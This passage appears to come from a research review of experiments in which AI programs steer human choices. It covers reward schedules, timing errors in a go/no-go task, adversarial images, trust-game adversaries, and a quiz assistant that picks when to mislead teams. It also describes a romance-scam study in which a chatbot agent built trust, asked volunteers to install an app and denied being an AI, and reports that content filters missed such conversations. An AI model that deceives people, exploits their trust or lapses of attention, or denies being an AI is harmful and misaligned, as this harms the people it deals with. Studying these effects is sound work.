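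When a simulated person chose the other square, the learned adversary rewarded the target square more often, while RaCaS stopped giving rewards until the person returned to the target. These nearly opposite responses produced nearly the same result. Both programs hid the other square's rewards, which may explain the similarity.

### How both claims can be right

The two papers' claims are compatible because they concern different tracks, which the organisers judged separately. The best fixed schedule was designed using a model, while the best reactive program was based on a hunch. RaCaS had an advantage over the CATIE schedule because only RaCaS could see each participant's choices. It beat the schedule by about five points, slightly less than the six points that the ability to react added in Dan and Loewenstein's simulations with Q-learners.

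| Schedule | Reacts to the person? | Where the design came from | Target-choice rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned adversary, Dezfouli and colleagues | Yes | Training on 484 people's records | 70% |
| RaCaS, Shani-Narkiss and colleagues | Yes | A hunch about patterns | 69.8% |
| CATIE schedule, Dan and colleagues | No | Optimisation on a model | about 65% |
| Hand-made fixed schedule, *Behind RaCaS* | No | Rules of thumb | about 64% |

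As the last row shows, the model had only a very small advantage over the best schedule designed by intuition. The RaCaS team entered its intuitive schedules in the static track. They put most of the target's rewards early, to make a good first impression. They held back some of the other square's rewards until the end and placed others just after a target reward, when they expected people to stay with the target because it had just worked. *Behind RaCaS* gives the best of these schedules roughly 64%, not significantly different from the static winner. Technion UK, however, states that the CATIE schedule significantly outperformed those based on intuition alone. Both statements could be true if the second compares CATIE with the intuitive entries as a group.

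Judging by these four results, a program's ability to watch the person matters more than whether its design came from a model or a hunch. This is the most practically relevant part of the evidence, since most online services can already see what their users choose.

The comparison between the learned adversary and RaCaS is less reliable, because the two were tested in separate experiments with different volunteers. If results varied equally within both groups, a true difference of about three points in either direction could easily have gone unnoticed. There is no sign that training produced a stronger effect than psychological insight.

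The insight also took effort. Colleagues clicked through hundreds of trials and talked about them, and rounds of informal testing and adjustment followed. The designers too were learning from human behaviour, but from a much smaller and richer set of observations than 484 lists of choices, which would not include a player's remark about having found the logic.

The records may also have limited what the network could learn. They came from fixed schedules, in which the rewards couldn't depend on whether a person stayed with one square, so they probably contained few examples of a reward pattern that unfolds while someone stays and breaks when they leave. An adversary trained on them would have had little chance of finding the RaCaS strategy. Training a new learner model on the RaCaS sessions might work better than either method alone, and so might an automated search over the program's settings,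 several of which Shani-Narkiss and colleagues admit were arbitrary.

Learning is therefore more likely to have an advantage when a company wants to steer people in hundreds of different situations and can't assign a psychologist to each. The two-squares task is a poor test of this advantage because it is simple enough for a few researchers to play themselves.

### What it cost the participants

Someone who ignores the feedback, by tossing a coin or always choosing the same square, collects 25 rewards on average. People who played against RaCaS tried to win as many rewards as they could but collected about 25.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from 25.

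Attentive people did earn more under the other entries, where those who split their choices fairly evenly (40% to 60% on the target) won 30.6 rewards on average and everyone else won 28.6. RaCaS participants earned three to five cents less than these groups, or roughly a twentieth of their total pay once the fixed fee of 40 cents is included. Dezfouli and colleagues did not report how much their adversary cost people in this task.

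People's attachment to a pattern explains only part of that loss. On some trials, RaCaS made both squares pay, but a player could collect only one of the two cents. This lowered the most that even a perfectly informed player could have won.

Among the people who played against RaCaS, those who chose fairly evenly won 28 rewards on average, and the rest won 24.6. The difference is probably due to the rewards that RaCaS left for the final trials, which people could collect if they were still willing to explore. Strongly steered participants explored less. They also tended to choose the target faster than the other square, which Shani-Narkiss and colleagues take as another sign that they had stopped exploring.

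The steering reinforced itself. About three quarters of the rewards that people found under RaCaS were on the target, which works out at roughly 19, compared with 6 on the other square. The target therefore gave a reward about 27% of the times someone chose it, and the other square about 21%. Participants who concluded that the target was better were reading their own experience correctly, but that experience was a biased sample, partly because of their own choices.

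### From one-cent rewards to real products

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues warn that a controlled experiment may not reflect the complexity of real decisions. The most important difference is that the two squares were identical, so the programs only had to sway people who had no preference to begin with. A shopper choosing between two phones has a budget, a friend's opinion and some memory of the last phone. None of these experiments shows that well-timed rewards could overcome a real preference.

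The stakes were also tiny. With only a cent at risk, people had little reason to think about exploring the other square or to worry about mistakes. They might be more careful with larger sums, but the experiments did not vary the size of the reward.

Field evidence suggests that gentle steering has little effect on average. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of *nudges*, small changes in how choices are presented, that found an average effect of 0.04 standard deviations after correcting for the tendency to publish only successes. The RaCaS effect was 1.16. The two figures measure different things, since a nudge is often a single change to one decision, while RaCaS had 100 turns with people who had no other information to guide their choices. Still, the gap is a reason not to assume that the 70% figure would hold in shops or apps.

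The experiment also had limits that a company would not face. A company doesn't have to reward both options equally. It can watch a customer for years instead of 100 clicks, and it can test a schedule on one group before using it on the next. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues call their result a lower bound on what RaCaS could achieve, because some of its design decisions were arbitrary and could be improved. That is fair for the two-squares task, but even a better-tuned program could have a smaller effect on people choosing between things they care about.

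The results best support the claim that truthful rewards can shift a large share of people's choices when they choose repeatedly between options that are about equally good and learn only about the one they pick. Choosing between two similar games or delivery services might come close to these conditions. Dezfouli and colleagues and the competition's organisers both kept the rewards equal on the two sides, so their experiments can't show how much reward people would give up. A more demanding test would make the target square worse, with perhaps 20 rewards against 30 for the other square, and measure how much of the preference remained.

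## Exploiting lapses of attention

A program can also cause people to make mistakes without changing their preferences, by timing an event for when they are likely to miss it. Such moments are partly predictable because people who watch for something rare get worse at noticing it over time. Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*.

### Why attention to rare events fades

The classic evidence comes from Norman Mackworth, who set out in the 1940s to find the best shift length for military airborne radar operators, according to Shalev in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. The operators' job looked easy but got harder the longer it lasted. In his Clock Test, people watched a pointer move round a dial in single steps and reported the occasional double step. Their detection accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session.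 In later experiments with other tasks, at least half of the loss usually came in the first 15 minutes. Rest breaks and feedback both helped.

Psychologists still disagree about why people's performance declines during vigilance tasks. In 1997 Robertson and colleagues blamed "mindlessness", meaning that people withdraw their effort from a dull job. The rival view is that watching is hard work and wears people out. Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) measured workload and stress in a traditional vigilance task and in a version that Robertson's team had designed to encourage mindless responding. They concluded that the decline reflects the limits of effortful attention, not mindlessness.

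The dispute over whether attention lapses from monotony or exhaustion matters to anyone who wants to cause mistakes. A burst of rare events should wake people up if monotony is the cause, but might make them perform worse if watching exhausts them.

### Changing only the order of events

Dezfouli and colleagues trained an adversary to exploit lapses in a *go/no-go task*. Participants see a sequence of 350 shapes. They must press the space bar for common shapes, such as an orange circle, but not for rare ones, such as a blue triangle. The rare shapes appear in 35 of the 350 trials (10%). The adversary could change the order of the shapes but not the number of rare ones.

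The researchers trained the learner model, a network of eight units, on the records of 770 people who had seen the shapes in random order. They then trained the adversary against this model, rewarding it whenever the model pressed for a rare shape or failed to press for a common one. When they tested the adversary on 139 new people, those people made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 under random order.

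That is 23% more errors, but only 2.2 more per person in 350 trials. Chance alone would be very unlikely to produce such a difference (p < 0.001). With groups of these sizes, this implies a gap of at least about 0.3 standard deviations, which psychologists would call small to moderate. Dezfouli and colleagues admit that the increase may seem modest, but argue that any significant change is an achievement in such a minimal task.

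Both averages exclude people who made 32 or more errors, roughly the worst quarter of the original group. The result therefore provides little evidence about the least attentive people, who might be the easiest to exploit. The reported gap is also too small if the adversary pushed some participants over the limit. But the researchers recruited the 139 people later than the 770, so differences between the groups may have contributed to the gap.

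This adversary was open-loop, meaning it received no information about the individual participant. On each trial it produced a probability that the next shape would be rare, so different participants could get different orders, but the rare shapes tended to come late. The adversary relied on how people's performance usually changes over a session and could not detect when a particular person's mind had wandered.

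A closed-loop version might do better, but Dezfouli and colleagues didn't test one on this task. It would probably be fast enough. The adversary ran in each participant's web browser because the gaps between trials were too short to consult a remote server, and an eight-unit learner model could presumably run there too.

### Why late works better than last

The adversary spread the rare shapes across the session but put more of them towards the end. Dezfouli and colleagues think it did this because it had to balance two effects. In the random-order records, people pressed for the rare shapes more often as the session went on, which favours showing them late. But if all 35 came at the end, people would have to stay alert for only a short period and would soon expect the rare shape.

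An example with invented numbers illustrates the balance. The session has five stretches of 70 trials. When a stretch contains seven rare shapes, people wrongly press for 16% of them in the first stretch, 22% in the second, and so on up to 40% in the fifth. Each rare shape beyond seven makes people more alert and lowers the error rate for that stretch by one percentage point, while each one fewer raises it by a point. A stretch with *n* rare shapes then produces *n* × (*b* + 7 − *n*) / 100 errors, where *b* is the percentage error rate for that stretch when it has seven rare shapes.

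| Trials | Error rate with 7 rare shapes | Spread evenly | Weighted towards the end | Packed into one block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–70 | 16% | 7 shapes, 1.12 errors | 1 shape, 0.22 errors | none |
| 71–140 | 22% | 7 shapes, 1.54 errors | 4 shapes, 1.00 errors | none |
| 141–210 | 28% | 7 shapes, 1.96 errors | 7 shapes, 1.96 errors | none |
| 211–280 | 34% | 7 shapes, 2.38 errors | 10 shapes, 3.10 errors | none |
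| 281–350 | 40% | 7 shapes, 2.80 errors | 13 shapes, 4.42 errors | 35 shapes, 4.20 errors |
| Total | | 9.8 errors | 10.7 errors | 4.2 errors |

Moving a rare shape from the first stretch to the last initially increases total errors, because people are more likely to get it wrong there. But each added shape also lowers the error rate for the other rare shapes in that stretch. Once the last stretch holds 13 rare shapes, moving the only one left in the first stretch would add 0.20 errors at the end and remove 0.22 at the start, so total errors would fall slightly. With all 35 rare shapes in the last stretch, the error rate there drops to 12%.

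The middle course gains only 0.9 errors in this example, less than the 2.2 in the experiment. A steeper decline over the session or a weaker alerting effect would increase the gain.

Fading attention may not have caused the late errors. People who have pressed the space bar hundreds of times also develop a habit of pressing it, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of habit and inattention. The adversary would exploit either one in the same way.

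The agent also had more control than most real manipulators would, because it decided the order of every event in the session. Someone who sends a fraudulent email can choose when it arrives but can't rearrange the rest of the inbox. The operator of an app or a game is closer to the agent's position, because they control the whole sequence.

### Images that mislead at a glance

Very short exposures also weaken attention, and researchers have used them to test whether images designed to fool machines can fool people. The technique starts with an image *X* and a false category *y*, and searches for an altered image *X*′ that minimises

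−log P(*y* | *X*′), with no colour value changing by more than ε

Here P(*y* | *X*′) is the probability that a neural network gives to the false category. A small ε, measured on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, keeps the altered image close to the original. People usually see the same picture with some noise, but the network may classify it as something else.

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) describes adversarial images designed to fool ten networks at once. The researchers added a layer to each network that blurred pictures roughly as the eye does. They then showed each image to 38 people for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by a burst of random patterns to interrupt visual processing. Participants chose between two categories, such as cat and dog. The changes to the images were large enough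 to notice, with ε, the limit on the change to each pixel, set at 32.

To check that the changes did more than degrade the picture, the researchers also tested images with the same changes added upside down. People made more errors when the changes were the right way up. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, which also reports this experiment, gives a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 9 percentage points for the increase in error rate, and a standardised effect size of 0.66.

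In another condition, neither answer was right. People might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. More than half the time, they picked the category that the image had been altered towards, though the bias was significant only when they answered quickly.

With unlimited time, people generally named the altered images correctly. But in a later test with cats and dogs and no time limit, the error rate was still 13.5%, compared with 8.9% for the flipped control. Some of the original effect may therefore have come from changes that hid useful details, which more time can't restore.

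The 2023 experiments removed the time limit and made the changes much smaller. Participants compared two nearly identical versions of one picture and answered questions such as which omelette looked more like a cat. Even when no colour value changed by more than two levels, people chose the version altered towards the category in the question on 52% of trials. A neural network not used to design the images did so on 85.3%.

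Two points above chance is a very small effect (0.18 standard deviations). When people had to name a single altered image, they made few errors, even with changes of 16 levels. The changes influenced a choice that had no right answer, much as well-timed rewards influenced the choice between two identical squares.

### Stronger effects, and what they mean

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found larger effects using networks trained partly on altered images, which makes the networks harder to fool. Changes that fool such a network have to be more meaningful, and these fooled people too. Participants saw an image for 200 milliseconds, then chose among nine animal categories. About 90% of their answers no longer named the original animal. When the researchers aimed for a particular wrong answer, participants gave it 60% of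 the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Changes of the same overall size had almost no effect when designed on an ordinary network.

Gaziv and colleagues limited the total change to an image, √(Σδᵢ²), to 30, where δᵢ is the change to one of its 150,528 colour values. Spread evenly, that is about 20 of the 255 brightness levels per value, so the changes were no larger in scale than those made in 2018. With photos from the internet and social media, 55% of answers named the intended animal, nearly as often as with the standard test images.

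It is less clear that these answers were lapses of attention. The effect of a lapse should shrink as people get longer to look, but the disruption stayed much the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds. Elsayed and colleagues had already asked whether an altered image fools viewers or has become a picture of something else. They concluded that their images fooled viewers, because people who weren't rushed still named the original object. If people keep seeing a bird in a photo that started as a dog, the picture may now contain a bird. A manipulator could still use such a picture, but it would work more by changing what the photo shows than by exploiting inattention.

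The method can also be tailored to individuals. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 18 people to identify about 500 ambiguous handwritten digits each, and tuned a network to each person's answers. They then used two people's networks to generate digits that one person should read as, for example, a 3 and the other as a 5. Tailoring raised the share of images that split a pair between the two intended digits by only about 3%. But among images that did split a pair, tailored ones were about 12% more likely than untailored ones to be read by each person as the digit meant for them. These results suggest that the networks had learned something about how each person sees, but not enough to control it reliably.

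Networks are still imperfect stand-ins for human vision. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to produce 1,008 images on which two hard-to-fool networks confidently disagreed. Sixty people then chose between the two networks' answers, with no time limit. Each of the four networks in the study matched individual choices only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

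The first figure had to average 50% across the networks, however well they predicted people, because whenever two networks disagree and a person must pick one of their answers, one network is right about the person and the other is wrong. The result does show that no network stood out as more human-like than the rest. A fairer comparison uses 17 other networks that had no part in making the images. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, whereas participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

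This is another case of covariate shift, and Reznik and colleagues searched for images that expose it. Gaziv and colleagues found that some changes carry over to people, so a manipulator would need to test the images on people to know which ones work.

### From seeing to choosing

Naming an animal is very different from buying something or voting. Elsayed's team and the 2023 researchers both worry that someone could alter a politician's photo to make the politician look more or less trustworthy, but neither group tested this. The 2023 researchers add that even a weak effect could matter if a program can apply it automatically to a very large audience. The same kind of search can also help viewers by making images easier to learn from.

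*Visual Persuasion* (2026) comes closer to everyday choices. Its experiments compared original images with versions that a program had edited once and versions that it had optimised further. People were substantially more likely to pick the optimised images than the originals. The program found the changes that swayed them without a human designer. Three optimisation methods won 52%, 51% and 48% of direct comparisons judged by people, with no statistically significant differences between them.

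However, people may have liked the optimised images for good reasons, such as a clearer view of the object, and not because of a lapse in attention. To show that a program had found a weak point in attention, an experiment would have to measure what people overlooked, such as a fee or a warning that they noticed in another layout. The go/no-go experiment meets this standard for lapses at particular moments, because each error is a failure to do what the participant had agreed to do.

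### Timing in decisions shared with AI

People increasingly make decisions with an AI system's advice, and how closely they check it changes with experience. They may check less closely after the advice has been good for a while. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, argue that security research has largely ignored this. They examined 9,275 papers on adversarial examples from 2021 to 2025 and found only nine that engaged meaningfully with human topics such as trust or perception. They used keywords and text similarity to narrow the list before checking it manually, so they may have missed some.

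Fan and colleagues then simulated a person and an AI system working through ten tasks while an attacker tampered with some of the AI's answers. The simulated person kept a running trust score that combined past experience with the latest result. The person followed the AI when the score was above a threshold and otherwise decided alone. The AI was right 80% of the time, and the person was right 90% of the time.

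Tampering more often was not more effective. Bad answers lowered the person's trust, and once the person stopped following the AI, further tampering had no effect. The go/no-go task has a similar trade-off. Showing too many rare shapes close together makes people attentive again, which reduces the inattention that the manipulation depends on.

The simulation also suggests what might protect people. A more accurate AI reduced the harm, but the person's own accuracy and a higher threshold for relying on the AI without checking both mattered more. More time to decide may also help. Earlier studies reviewed by Fan and colleagues found that people under tight deadlines tend to follow the AI's advice, while people with more time can check it and are more accurate.

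These results are only as reliable as the assumed rule for trust, because the simulation had no human participants. In the quiz experiment by Musaffar and colleagues, by contrast, an assistant planned its wrong answers against real teams. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that how much people rely on advice varies far more between individuals and situations than the simulation's fixed rules allow. They propose letting users ask for explanations and adding unpredictable cross-checks, but warn that too many warnings could make people distrust good advice.

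## Gaining trust and then using it up

A simulated attacker who tampers with an AI's advice has to give bad answers sparingly, because each one lowers the person's trust. In experiments with real people, programs have also built up trust, sometimes taking a loss to do so, and then exploited it.

### A game of investment and repayment

For their third experiment, Dezfouli and colleagues chose a standard game between an investor and a trustee. In each of ten rounds, the investor receives 20 units and may send any part of them to the trustee. The experimenter triples whatever the investor sends, and the trustee decides how much to send back. If the investor sends *I* units and the trustee returns *R*, they earn:

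investor: 20 − *I* + *R*

trustee: 3*I* − *R*

Together they earn 20 + 2*I*, so larger investments leave more to share. But Hula, Vilares and colleagues (2018) explain in *A model of risk and mental state shifts during social interaction* why an investor would never send money if both players were purely selfish. A selfish trustee returns nothing in the last round, so the investor should send nothing then. The trustee therefore has no reason to repay in the ninth round, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Real investors are more trusting and sent about half their money on average in records of 93 pairs.

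Poor returns quickly damaged that trust. In one pair, the trustee returned little in round three and the investor sent nothing in round four, and the same happened in rounds six and seven. After a generous repayment in round eight, the investor resumed with only small investments, and the trustee kept everything in the last round. In simulations using an earlier model of the game, the investor sent nothing after those poor returns in only 11% and 13.5% of runs, so Hula and colleagues added a parameter for irritation. A trustee who wants an investor's money has to avoid provoking the investor too early.

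### The same method with two objectives

In Dezfouli and colleagues' experiment, people were the investors and a trained adversary was the trustee. The adversary could return 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled investment. The learner model came from the records of 232 people who had played against a trustee that repaid at random. Those people generally invested more after getting a larger share back, which gives a trustee a way to influence them.

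The selfish adversary's reward in each round was its own earnings, 3*I* − *R*. An invented example shows how such an agent might earn more by being generous first. Suppose two rounds remain and a cautious investor sends 4 units, which become 12. If the trustee keeps all 12 and the investor sends another 4, the trustee ends with 24. If it returns 9 instead and the investor responds by sending 16, the trustee can keep all 48 and end with 51. The investor then ends with 29, compared with 40 for never investing.

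The trained adversary played much like this against 209 people. It started with high repayments and then cut them sharply. When someone invested only about a fifth of their money in the early rounds, it returned up to 75%. In the last round it returned nothing.

The second adversary played against 155 people, and its objective was to equalize total earnings. Setting the two formulas equal gives *R* = 2*I* − 10. If the investor sends 10 units, the trustee receives 30 and should return a third of that, or 10, which leaves both with 20.

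| Investor sends | Trustee receives | Repayment that equalises earnings | Each player earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| 10 | 30 | 10 (33%) | 20 |
| 15 | 45 | 20 (44%) | 25 |
| 20 | 60 | 30 (50%) | 30 |

The adversary couldn't return exactly a third in a single round, because its nearest options were 25% and 50%. But only the totals counted, so it could mix the two. For example, if a person invests 10 units in each of three rounds, two repayments of 25% and one of 50% leave both players with 60 units. Dezfouli and colleagues report that the adversary returned around 30% when people invested about 10 units.

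If the investor puts in less than 5 units, they stay ahead even if the trustee returns nothing, so this adversary has to encourage larger investments before it can even out the totals. Like the selfish adversary, it repaid small early investments generously. Later its repayments became proportional to the investments, which rose over the rounds.

The selfish adversary earned significantly more than either the fair adversary or a trustee that repaid at random. The fair adversary left a significantly smaller gap between the players' earnings than either of the others (p < 0.001 for both results). Both adversaries did slightly worse with people than in simulation.

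The two adversaries differed only in their objectives. Both would have repaid a cautious investor generously at first, so the investor could not have told from those early repayments which one they were playing. Someone auditing such a system would need to see its objective or watch a whole game.

Equal earnings are also a narrow idea of fairness. An investor who sends 10 units and gets 10 back earns 20, the same as if they had kept the money, so the trustee receives the entire gain. The investor profits from an equal split only by sending more than 10 units. Whether it is acceptable to steer people towards such a result is a separate moral question.

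Planning in this game is hard if each player tries to work out what the other is thinking. Hula, Montague and Dayan (2015), in *Monte Carlo Planning Method Estimates Planning Horizons during Interactive Social Exchange*, note that earlier studies looked only two rounds ahead because of the computation required. The adversary avoided most of this difficulty because it trained against a frozen model of the investor. That model was small and did not explicitly represent guilt, irritation or guesses about the trustee's intentions, but training against it still produced both strategies.

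However, a trustee that repays at random is easy to beat. A simple rule, such as returning half until the last round and then nothing, might also have earned a lot. The experiment didn't test such a rule, so it can't show how much the training added. The stakes were also small, at one cent per unit, and people might become warier after losing money to the selfish adversary once.

### An assistant that chooses when to mislead

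The investors could see exactly how much the trustee had returned, but people receiving advice have to judge whether the adviser is mistaken. A group may have other advisers for comparison. Musaffar and colleagues tested this with 25 teams of three students, who answered 25 rounds of trivia questions with an AI assistant.

In each round, the players first answered alone. They then saw the AI's answer, talked it over, and divided points among themselves and the AI according to whose answer they trusted. The team scored the points it had given to whoever was right, and then learned the correct answer. A team could therefore do well even if most of its members were wrong, as long as it trusted whoever was right.

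For the first ten rounds, the assistant made no strategic choices and was right 75% of the time. Musaffar and colleagues' accuracy figures suggest that the players got only about four in ten questions right then, so trusting the assistant was sensible, and a team that refused to would have lost points. In the remaining 15 rounds, the assistant chose when to give a wrong answer.

To predict the team's trust, one version of the assistant used a formula from earlier research on trust in robots, which treats a person's trust *t* as a draw from a Beta distribution, a family of probability curves on the range from 0 to 1:

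*t* ~ Beta(1 + *w*ₛ*n*ₛ, 1 + *w*_f *n*_f)

Here *n*ₛ and *n*_f count the adviser's right and wrong answers so far, and the weights *w*ₛ and *w*_f measure how strongly the person reacts to each kind. Average trust is the first number in the brackets divided by the sum of the two. Suppose an assistant has been right eight times and wrong twice. If both weights are 1, average trust is 9/12, or 75%, and another mistake lowers it to 9/13, or 69%. If mistakes count three times as much, average trust is 9/16, or 56%, and another mistake lowers it to 9/19, or 47%.

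Musaffar and colleagues adapted the formula to teams by letting people react differently to humans and to the AI, and by making each player's trust in the four members add up to one. They estimated the weights from the first ten rounds. The other version used a neural network that learned from earlier teams. Its record of past performance covered only the last five rounds, partly because people tend to judge others on recent events.

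After the players had answered alone, the assistant compared giving a right answer with giving a wrong one. For each, it estimated the immediate effect on the team's score and how the team would divide its points in later rounds, then added up the damage over the rounds it could plan for. This let it weigh the harm a wrong answer would do now against the trust it would lose later.

The assistant could choose whether to mislead only when some players were right and others were wrong. To simplify the planning, the researchers had it answer correctly when all three players were right and incorrectly when all three were wrong. When it chose to mislead, it backed the player with the best record so far, provided that player was wrong this time, which gave the false answer a credible human supporter.

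Thirteen teams faced the version with the neural network, and their average score per round fell significantly compared with the first ten rounds (p < 0.01). The other twelve faced the version with the formula, and their scores also fell, but not significantly (p = 0.12). The difference between the two versions was significant (p < 0.05). The experiment therefore gives good evidence that the neural network version harmed the teams, but only weak evidence that the formula version did.

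It is less clear how much of that harm came from good timing. The assistant gave wrong answers in both versions, and one that gave just as many at random would also have lowered the teams' scores, but none of the 25 teams played with such an assistant. No team played all 25 rounds with an honest assistant either, which would have shown whether scores fall as people tire. The mix of easy and hard questions hardly changed between the two periods, so harder questions probably don't explain the lower scores.

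Teams gave fewer and fewer points to the AI's answers as the attack went on. The trend was clear with the network version (p < 0.001) and weaker with the other. Musaffar and colleagues describe this loss of trust as quick, but say it came only after significant harm. Players relied on the AI more on hard questions, where they were least able to spot a false answer.

The players learned much less about one another. Over the same 15 rounds, they barely increased the points they gave to their best player's answers or reduced those they gave to their worst player's. One possible reason is that the assistant tended to side with the best player when that player was wrong, which could have damaged the reputations of both. The players' abilities may also have been too similar to tell apart.

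Language models didn't provide a reliable defence. When Musaffar and colleagues gave several models the teams' results and chat logs and asked them to assign the points, the attack lowered the models' scores too. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons step by step, did slightly better than the human teams overall, but its score fell more than most models' scores did during the attack, partly because it had started higher.

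The attacker also needed to find out after every round who had been right. Many real decisions, such as choosing a medical treatment, give slow or ambiguous feedback. This would make it harder for the attacker to plan, but also harder for its victims to notice that anything was wrong.

### Explanations that keep trust in wrong answers

An adviser may lose less trust for each wrong answer if it explains the answer well. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) tested this with 205 people, who each saw 40 multiple-choice questions with an AI's answer and a short explanation. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they based the rating on.

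A language model wrote the explanations to set specifications. Some reasoned step by step, for example, while others used an analogy. The evidence was a citation or statistic, a formula, or nothing beyond the model's own account. The tone was neutral, flattering or sympathetic, and the text was plain or had visual emphasis, which made 126 combinations in all. To measure the effect of a framing, the researchers subtracted the average trust in right answers from the average trust in wrong answers with that framing.

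On about 65% of trials, people said they had relied mainly on the explanation. On those trials, wrong answers scored an average of 4.53 and right ones 4.59, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When people relied on their own knowledge, the averages were 4.47 and 5.76. Across all trials, wrong answers scored about 0.4 points lower than right ones, so participants did notice some of the errors. The scores were nearly equal only when people were judging the explanation and had little else to judge by.

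People trusted wrong answers most when the explanations sounded like an expert wrote them. The two most successful combinations used citations or statistics in a neutral tone, and people trusted these wrong answers 0.91 and 0.86 points more than right ones. Flattery and sympathy usually did worse than a neutral tone, and a formal proof with flattery was among the least convincing combinations. The exact ranking is less reliable. The 205 people rated 30 wrong answers each, so a combination had only about 49 ratings on average, and formulas in a neutral tone appear among both the ten best and the ten worst combinations.

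Whether people could check the answer mattered more. On easy questions, wrong answers averaged 3.69 and right ones 4.98. On hard questions, people trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. The subject made a similar difference:

| Subject | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
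| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |

A reader can find the gap in a logical argument by following it, but can't tell a false medical statistic from a true one without already knowing the figure. That may explain the pattern, though the participants were not trained professionals, and doctors might have caught the medical errors.

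The least educated and the youngest participants differed least in how much they trusted right and wrong answers. People with at most some college education trusted wrong answers only 0.19 points less than right ones, compared with 0.56 for those with a bachelor's degree and 0.59 for those with a master's. The gap was 0.14 among people aged 18 to 24 and 1.07 among those aged 65 and over, although the oldest group was small. Each person gave 40 ratings, but Fan and colleagues treated every rating as a separate observation, so the differences between groups are less certain than they look.

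People who already trusted AI strongly are harder to classify. Fan and colleagues count them among the most vulnerable because they rated wrong answers 4.61 on average, higher than other groups did. But they rated right answers 5.78, and the gap between the two ratings was also the largest of any group. They rated all answers generously, which is a different weakness from failing to tell good answers from bad.

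Trust fell slowly, although three quarters of the answers were wrong. The average rating dropped from about 4.9 to 4.5 over the 40 questions, and whether the previous answer had been right made no measurable difference to the next rating. In the trivia experiment, teams saw the correct answer after every round, and their trust in the AI fell within 15 rounds. Clear feedback may therefore protect people better than repeated exposure does.

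These ratings aren't decisions. Someone can give an answer 4 out of 7 and still look it up before acting on it.

### A week of texting before a request

Criminals who run romance scams spend weeks or months befriending someone by text before proposing a fake investment. In summer 2026, news outlets reported that AI was better at this than people. Prada (2026), in *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds*, described a contest between a chatbot and a human scammer, but no real scammers took part in the underlying experiment (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025, *Love, Lies, and Language Models*).

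The human operators came from the first author's university and had six hours of training based on scammers' methods. Greenberg (2026), in *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans*, reports that the researchers called their human texter an expert in romance scams. But according to the researchers' paper, the operators lacked a real scammer's months of practice, and their results probably understate what a criminal group could achieve.

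Volunteers believed they were taking part in a study of how people form relationships online. For seven days they texted two partners, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each, and didn't know that one was a language-model agent. Both partners kept the conversation friendly but not romantic. The agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, with extra software that gave it a memory and made it reply at a human pace. Unlike the selfish trustee, it had no training for this task and did not choose when to make the request, which the researchers scheduled for the seventh day.

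Of the 32 people who enrolled, ten withdrew, mostly for lack of time or interest. On a scale from 1 to 5, the remaining 22 gave the AI an average trust score of 3.78 and the human 3.31 (p = 0.007). The difference was clearest for emotional trust and the feeling of connection, but for reliability it could have been due to chance (p = 0.076).

On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Ten people (46%) agreed to the AI's request and four (18%) agreed to the human's. Everyone received both requests, so the strength of this evidence depends on how many people agreed to both. If all four who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the AI's, the probability of a gap at least this large by chance alone is about 3% by an exact paired test, and if none of them did, it is about 18%.

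The human and the AI also made different requests. According to Greenberg, the human suggested a video game, while the AI asked people to try an app it claimed to have coded itself. The researchers wanted to avoid raising suspicion with two identical requests, but people may be more willing to help a friend test their work than to play a game they haven't asked for. Swapping the requests for half the volunteers would have let the researchers separate the effect of the partner from that of the request. The higher trust score is therefore better evidence for the AI's advantage than the compliance rates are.

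Part of that advantage may have come from the AI's attentiveness. Volunteers sent 70 to 80% of their messages to the AI, and several described it as a good listener. A program can give someone attentive replies all day, without the boredom or other work that would interrupt a person. This would help a criminal too, but it doesn't require unusual skill at persuasion. Research on short persuasive conversations examines that skill more directly.

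Only one volunteer decided unprompted that a partner was a chatbot. When the researchers revealed that one of the two partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers picked the right one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, since the volunteers could now reinterpret oddities they had earlier excused. Choosing between two partners is also much easier than suspecting a friend without a reason. A warning that one partner might be a machine could have helped, but the experiment didn't test this.

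The agent denied being an AI when volunteers asked. In later tests that Greenberg describes, the researchers instructed newer models to pose as humans. Gemini 3.1 Pro never admitted to being an AI. Claude Opus 5 and ChatGPT 5.5 admitted it when someone told them the deception was unethical and demanded an admission. When simply asked, ChatGPT told the truth in fewer than half of conversations and Claude in none. Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that the original experiment did not reflect its current safeguards, and that Opus 5 had responded appropriately in 97% of simulated romance-scam conversations. The researchers think this figure probably covers complete scams, including the request for money, and not the friendly stage they studied.

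The friendly stage is hard to police because it contains so little that is objectionable. Gressel and colleagues ran three commercial content filters on 250 artificial conversations from the early stages of a romance scam, and no filter flagged any of them for the right reason. One of the filters, Llama Guard 3, had flagged 97.6% of conversations in which a scammer made threats about unpaid tax.

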